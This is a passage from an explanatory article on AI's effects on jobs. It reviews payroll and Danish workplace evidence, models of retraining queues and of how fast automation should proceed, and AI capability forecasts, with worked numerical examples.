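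The payroll study found no clear employment gap among workers aged 50 and over, but it may be unable to detect one as small as Sanzenbacher's results imply. The most and least exposed fifths of workers in Sanzenbacher's data differ by at least 40 points of exposure, which implies roughly one extra exit a year for every 100 workers. Over three and a half years, those exits would lower employment by about 4% if employers replaced nobody. The payroll study estimates a gap of about 1% for this age group, with a margin of error from a 7% shortfall to a 5% advantage.

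Payroll records count an accountant who moves to another firm as a departure, just like one who stops working. If fewer people change employers, total departures can fall even while more people stop working.

Sanzenbacher warns that other events could distort the result. Government cuts to research funding may have hit exposed occupations especially hard, which would exaggerate AI's effect. A boom in AI start-ups may be supporting jobs such as data science, which would hide some of that effect.

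### What happened at workplaces that use AI

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could test whether the Danish employers that use AI are the ones hiring fewer people, which comparing occupations can't show. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, and linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

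Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain or loss.

Employment of young workers had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. The estimates allow for a fall of at most a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the total fall of about 0.6 points. Other causes account for the remaining three-quarters or more.

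That limit applies only to the effect of an employer's own adoption. If an accounting firm stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work in two years, it would count as a workplace without AI, and its cut in hiring would make adoption look harmless. The same would happen if the firm stopped hiring because it had lost clients to a competitor that used AI. The data also end before AI agents were in wide use.

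The US payroll records don't identify employers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't run the same test. They found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. States with heavy AI use may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of employers.

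Danish workers' tasks changed more than their pay. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work. At workplaces with AI initiatives, 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% at other workplaces.

Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. By December 2024, users' hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users' hours, because more users had recently moved into that occupation. Most of the extra moves were into IT support and office work. There was no such increase in accounting or teaching, which require years of formal education.

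Danish chatbot users who switched occupations typically moved to better-paid ones that were even more exposed to AI. Trainees in the US public program, by contrast, gained more when they trained for less exposed occupations. The Danish switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but people usually change occupation because they have found something better. It is also unclear whether chatbots helped them move or whether people new to an occupation had more use for a chatbot.

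The survey sampled people who were working in exposed occupations in June 2024, so it can't show whether AI pushed people out of them. To find out, Humlum and Vestergaard followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT was released. Those whose employers later encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than others to change occupation.

### Who could cope with losing a job

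Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity scores occupations by how well their workers could adjust to losing their jobs. Ahn and Carollo report that many workers highly exposed to AI also score high on adaptive capacity. Clerical and administrative workers are the main exception.

A high score is less reassuring if hiring has slowed in the occupations these workers would move to. The chances of finding a job have fallen most for the most exposed workers. Savings would help support them during a longer job search but would not speed it up.

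Women's occupations are more exposed to AI than men's at every age, and in the payroll data employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. Smith (2026) found in a Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, that men's employment also grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of that difference.

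### Software engineers and mathematicians

Software engineers' work can change greatly while they keep their jobs. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

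Anthropic sells AI and is growing quickly, so its engineers are unusually likely to keep their jobs. Elsewhere, the payroll data show falling employment among young software developers, and Ahn and Carollo cite research that found slower employment growth for coders. Experienced engineers can use what they already know to judge the AI's code, but graduates have had less time to develop that judgment and may now find fewer junior jobs where they can learn it.

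For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

These answers describe expectations, and the people who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't. But workers can change careers because of what they expect, before any jobs disappear, as programmers did when they left Flash while there was still plenty of work. If a mathematician moves straight into a job in industry, neither layoff counts nor the unemployment rate would record the exit.

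## How the speed of change affects workers

When an occupation shrinks mainly through reduced hiring, existing workers have time to retire or find other work. A faster fall in demand would give them less time. Most past transitions were slow, so economists have little direct evidence of how a fast one would affect a whole economy. They therefore use models that keep the total amount of automation the same and change only its speed.

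### A queue for retraining

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a working paper from February, argues that the speed of job losses alone can push people out of work permanently. Displaced workers have to retrain before they can take other jobs, and an economy can retrain only so many people at once. When workers lose their jobs faster than that, some give up and don't come back. The same job losses therefore cause more permanent exits if they happen over fewer years.

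In the model, automation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Let a be the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, running from 0 to 1, and κ (kappa) the speed of adoption:

da/dt = κ × a × (1 − a)

If automation eventually displaces a share i of the workforce, the share displaced each year is:

Φ = i × κ × a × (1 − a)

The product a × (1 − a) is largest when automation is half complete, at ½ × ½ = ¼, so the peak inflow is i × κ / 4. Suppose AI eventually automates 20% of tasks (i = 0.2) and each task employs one worker. At a speed of κ = 0.2, the peak is 0.2 × 0.2 / 4, or 1% of the workforce a year, and at κ = 0.6 it is 3%. Going from 10% to 90% of the eventual automation takes 22 years at the slower speed and just over seven years at the faster one.

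In a workforce of 170 million, those peaks are 1.7 million and 5.1 million people a year. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.5 million displaced US workers a year from 2023 to 2025, for all reasons.

Displaced workers join a pool, U, of people who are retraining or searching. They leave it at rate ρ (rho) by finding new work and at rate μ (mu) by giving up:

dU/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ) × U

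dL/dt = ρ × U

dD/dt = μ × U

L is employment in the work that AI can't do, and D is the number of people who have left the labor force for good. Pay in the remaining work, w, falls as retrained people arrive, and the rate of giving up depends on pay and on congestion, q:

w = w₀ × (L₀ / L)^(1/σ)

μ = μ₀ + μ₁ × q − μ₂ × w, where q = Φ / (ρ × U)

Here w₀ and L₀ are the starting values, and σ measures how easily employers absorb extra workers. Congestion is the number of people joining the pool relative to the number finding work. The rate μ can't fall below zero.

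Levy Yeyati simulated an economy in which automation eventually displaces 35% of workers. At the slower adoption speed of 0.15, 6.8% of the working-age population permanently leaves the labor force, compared with 14.7% at the faster speed of 1. Pay in the remaining work is lower under fast adoption for the first 33 years. After that it is higher, because fewer people have completed retraining and can compete for the jobs.

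Total labor income hardly differs between the two paths. It is higher under fast adoption for the first 76 years and ends up 0.7% lower. The model's case against fast adoption therefore depends on how much harm permanent exit does beyond the lost pay. Levy Yeyati calculates a best adoption speed of 0.36, well below an illustrative market speed of 0.90, but only by assuming that a year of permanent exit is five times as harmful as a year of unemployment.

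### Is there really a limit on retraining?

The February model has no fixed limit on how many people can retrain. The number who find new work, ρ × U, is proportional to the pool of people waiting, U. For a given inflow, a larger pool also lowers q, which makes people less likely to give up.

The November version, *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), corrects this by adding a ceiling, Z, on how many people can return to work each year:

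returns to work = Z × (1 − e^(−ρ₀ × U / Z))

The rate ρ₀ applies when there is no queue. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce and ρ₀ is 1.26 a year, so a worker with nobody else in the queue waits about nine and a half months on average. If 1% of the workforce is waiting, the average wait is about a year. If 5% is waiting, it is about 2.1 years, because the queue is five times as long but only 2.4 times as many people get through each year.

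The table shows the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force when a technology takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and when it takes 4.4 years.

| Ceiling, as a share of the workforce a year | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| 1.3% | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Levy Yeyati took the 8.0% from a January 2024 survey of displaced US workers and adjusted the model to reproduce it. The ceiling is an assumption, and in the main scenario it equals the peak inflow under slower adoption. The 26.0% therefore depends on the ceiling being that low and on workers responding to waiting as assumed.

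Nobody has measured the ceiling. For the United States, 2.6% of the workforce is about 4.5 million people a year, while the main federal program trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 program year. The ceiling therefore has to cover every way back to work, including finding a job without retraining, as most displaced workers do. In that case, a shortage of courses may limit people less than a shortage of vacancies, which a larger training budget would not fix.

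### Permanent exit and new jobs

The evidence that displaced workers leave work permanently is mixed. Roughly half of the older telephone operators displaced by automatic exchanges had no job ten years later. But after four years, displaced workers too young for wage insurance had caught up with those who qualified, so for many of them the return to work was only delayed. If people who give up during a rush of layoffs return once the queue clears, the model overstates the harm from rapid change.

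The February model also leaves out the extra demand that higher productivity creates. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this exaggerates both permanent exit and the case for intervention. An extension adds new kinds of work, so that pay depends on the amount of work only people can do, T, relative to the number of people available to do it:

w = w₀ × (T / L)^(1/σ)

Suppose T and L both start at 80% of the workforce and σ is 1.5. If retraining raises L to 90% and no new work appears, pay falls by 7.6%. If new work also raises T to 90%, pay doesn't fall. The outcome depends on both how much new work appears and how quickly, since a small amount can't employ everyone even if it appears at once.

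### Who gives up waiting

In Levy Yeyati (2026), *Too Old to Adjust*, older workers retrain more slowly and give up more readily. For example, if younger workers find new work at a rate of 20% a year and give up at a rate of 2%, then 2/22, or 9%, of them eventually give up. If the rates for older workers are 12% and 5%, then 5/17, or 29%, of them eventually give up.

Older workers can therefore account for much of the permanent exit even when a technology mostly displaces the young. At these rates, older workers would make up about half of those who left permanently even if they were only a quarter of those displaced. The best speed in the model is about 0.35 when three-quarters of displaced workers are young, and 0.24 when about a third are.

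These models count only people who lose a job. They leave out graduates who can't find a first job in accounting, although those graduates may be applying for the same openings as displaced accountants.

### When faster change helps

In the queue models, workers gain little from a faster transition except less competition after others have given up. Grigsby and Zorzi (2026), in *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts*, model an economy in which demand for labor falls in one sector and rises in another. Workers in the model differ in age and skill, and can move up to better jobs over their careers. When the transition is faster, more workers gain from it, but the largest losses are bigger. Lifetime earnings don't fall steadily as the transition speeds up.

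To see how this can happen, suppose accounting and a growing occupation both pay $70,000 today. At some point, pay in accounting drops to $50,000 and pay in the growing occupation rises to $90,000. All the accountants have 20 years left to work. Two-thirds of them can move at a one-time cost of $150,000, and the rest can't move. The table shows the change in lifetime earnings, after moving costs and ignoring interest.

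| When pay changes | Can move | Can't move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20 years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| In 15 years | −$50,000 | −$100,000 | −$67,000 |
| In 10 years | +$50,000 | −$200,000 | −$33,000 |
| In 5 years | +$150,000 | −$300,000 | $0 |

If the change comes in 15 years, accountants who can switch occupations bear the full cost of switching but get only five years of higher pay. If it comes in five years, they get 15 years of higher pay. Accountants who can't switch spend more years on low pay the sooner the change comes. Speeding up the change from 15 years to five therefore eliminates the average loss but triples the largest loss.

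Grigsby and Zorzi found a similar pattern when they modeled the shift to clean energy. Finishing the transition in 2050 instead of 2060 reduces average losses but makes the largest losses a fifth bigger. Faster adoption of AI could have the same effect if AI creates well-paid jobs as quickly as it eliminates them. If pay in the example's growing occupation stayed at $70,000, nobody would gain, and a faster change would make every loss larger.

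### Workers who can't borrow

Workers who will eventually recover their pay may still need money in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that this gives even a government that doesn't care about inequality a reason to slow automation.

Because pay partly recovers after a layoff, displaced workers would like to borrow against their future pay, but many can't. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate when they decide how much to automate, so they put too little weight on the early years, when displaced workers are shortest of money.

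Suppose an accountant with no savings can spend $30,000 this year and $60,000 in four years. In Beraja and Zorzi's main calculations, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. Leaving impatience aside, the accountant would give up as much as $2 in four years for $1 now. At 2% interest, a firm would give up only $1.08 in four years for $1 now. Slowing automation can therefore help the accountant even if it lowers their later pay by more than it raises their pay today.

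Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to the decline of routine occupations in the United States since 1980. In the model, half of the automation happens within 16 years if the government does not intervene. The best policy slows this to 22 years by taxing automation at roughly 5% to 7% in the first decade and lowering the tax to about zero by year 25.

Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, partly because firms become less valuable. The overall gain is 0.20%. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), a working paper version, had estimated a gain of 4%. The size of the benefit is therefore much less certain than the argument for it.

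If the government could lend or give displaced workers enough money, this reason for slowing automation would disappear. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements worth about $19,000 per automated worker would help those workers as much as the tax on automation does, and would cost about $1.1 trillion in total. Taxing the other workers until they were no better off than under slower automation would cover only a small part of that cost.

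### Is it worth slowing adoption?

The main objection to slowing adoption is that it also postpones the benefits. If AI eventually raises output by 10%, delaying the entire gain by a year loses about a tenth of one year's output. Beraja and Zorzi account for this loss, but automation in their model raises consumption by only 5.3% over 40 years, so the loss is small. They also found that slowing automation helps more when pay in the two kinds of occupation diverges faster than it did historically. Fast, productive AI would therefore increase both the benefits and the losses from delay.

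In the November version of the queue model, Levy Yeyati calculates how large the productivity gain must be to justify faster adoption. If only output is counted, cutting the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years is worthwhile when AI's remaining gain is at least 12.0%. The threshold falls to 7.2% if time outside work is worth 58% of the earnings a person gives up. Two scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imply gains of 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. Only the 9.4% gain would justify the faster transition, and only if time outside work is counted.

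Those scenarios date from 2024, and AI has advanced rapidly since then, so the gain could be much larger. But more capable AI could also displace more people. If it eventually automates 45% of work instead of 35%, the 7.2% threshold rises to 9.9%.

Employers may adopt AI too quickly because, unless the law requires it, they don't pay for the delays they cause other workers. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, a worker displaced at the peak loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and lengthens the queue, which costs other workers another 1.29 years. If the same worker lost the job five years later, the cost to others would be 0.46 years.

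Expanding the routes back to work makes a faster transition safer, so it is usually better to try this before slowing adoption. Even a small rise in the ceiling would help. If the ceiling grew by 5% a year, the threshold would fall from 7.2% to 6.5%. If the ceiling were very low, however, many workers would leave even under slow adoption, and slowing it further would prevent fewer of them from leaving.

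A tax on automation would also be hard to target. Beraja and Zorzi's argument applies to technology that replaces workers, but the same accounting software can replace one accountant and make another more productive. They suggest temporarily reducing subsidies for automation, or requiring firms to pay severance or higher payroll taxes after automation-related layoffs. Officials would then have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, the same difficulty that slowed Trade Adjustment Assistance.

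### If AI also learns the new job

All of these models assume that workers can move into jobs that won't be automated. In the queue models, AI never learns to do the work people retrain for, and Beraja and Zorzi include an occupation that firms can't automate. Without that assumption, people may have to retrain more than once.

Let e be the share of people who give up each time they enter the queue, and p the share of those finding new work who later lose it to AI and have to start again. The share who eventually leave for good is:

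e / (1 − p × (1 − e))

If p is one half, the share of workers who leave rises from the November version's 8.0% to 15% under slower adoption, and from 26.0% to 41% under faster adoption. The true shares would probably be higher, because people returning to the queue would make it longer and would also be older.

Faster change makes retraining a worse investment. In the earlier example, an accountant spent $70,000, including lost pay, on a two-year course that raised later earnings by $6,000 a year. At 3% interest, the new job has to last about 15 years to cover that cost. If AI is going to take over the new job before then, the accountant would be better off if it did so before the course began. But AI could also make retraining cheaper by lowering the skill that new jobs require, as Althoff and Reichardt expect.

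Forecasts differ on how fast AI will improve. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast relies heavily on an estimate that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI.

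The same group forecast slower progress in February. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected this to take longer after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

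An accountant who started a two-year course in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2028, after the date in the November forecast but within the February range. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and employers could take years longer to adopt it, particularly for physical work. A course for electricians may therefore keep its value longer than one in financial analysis.
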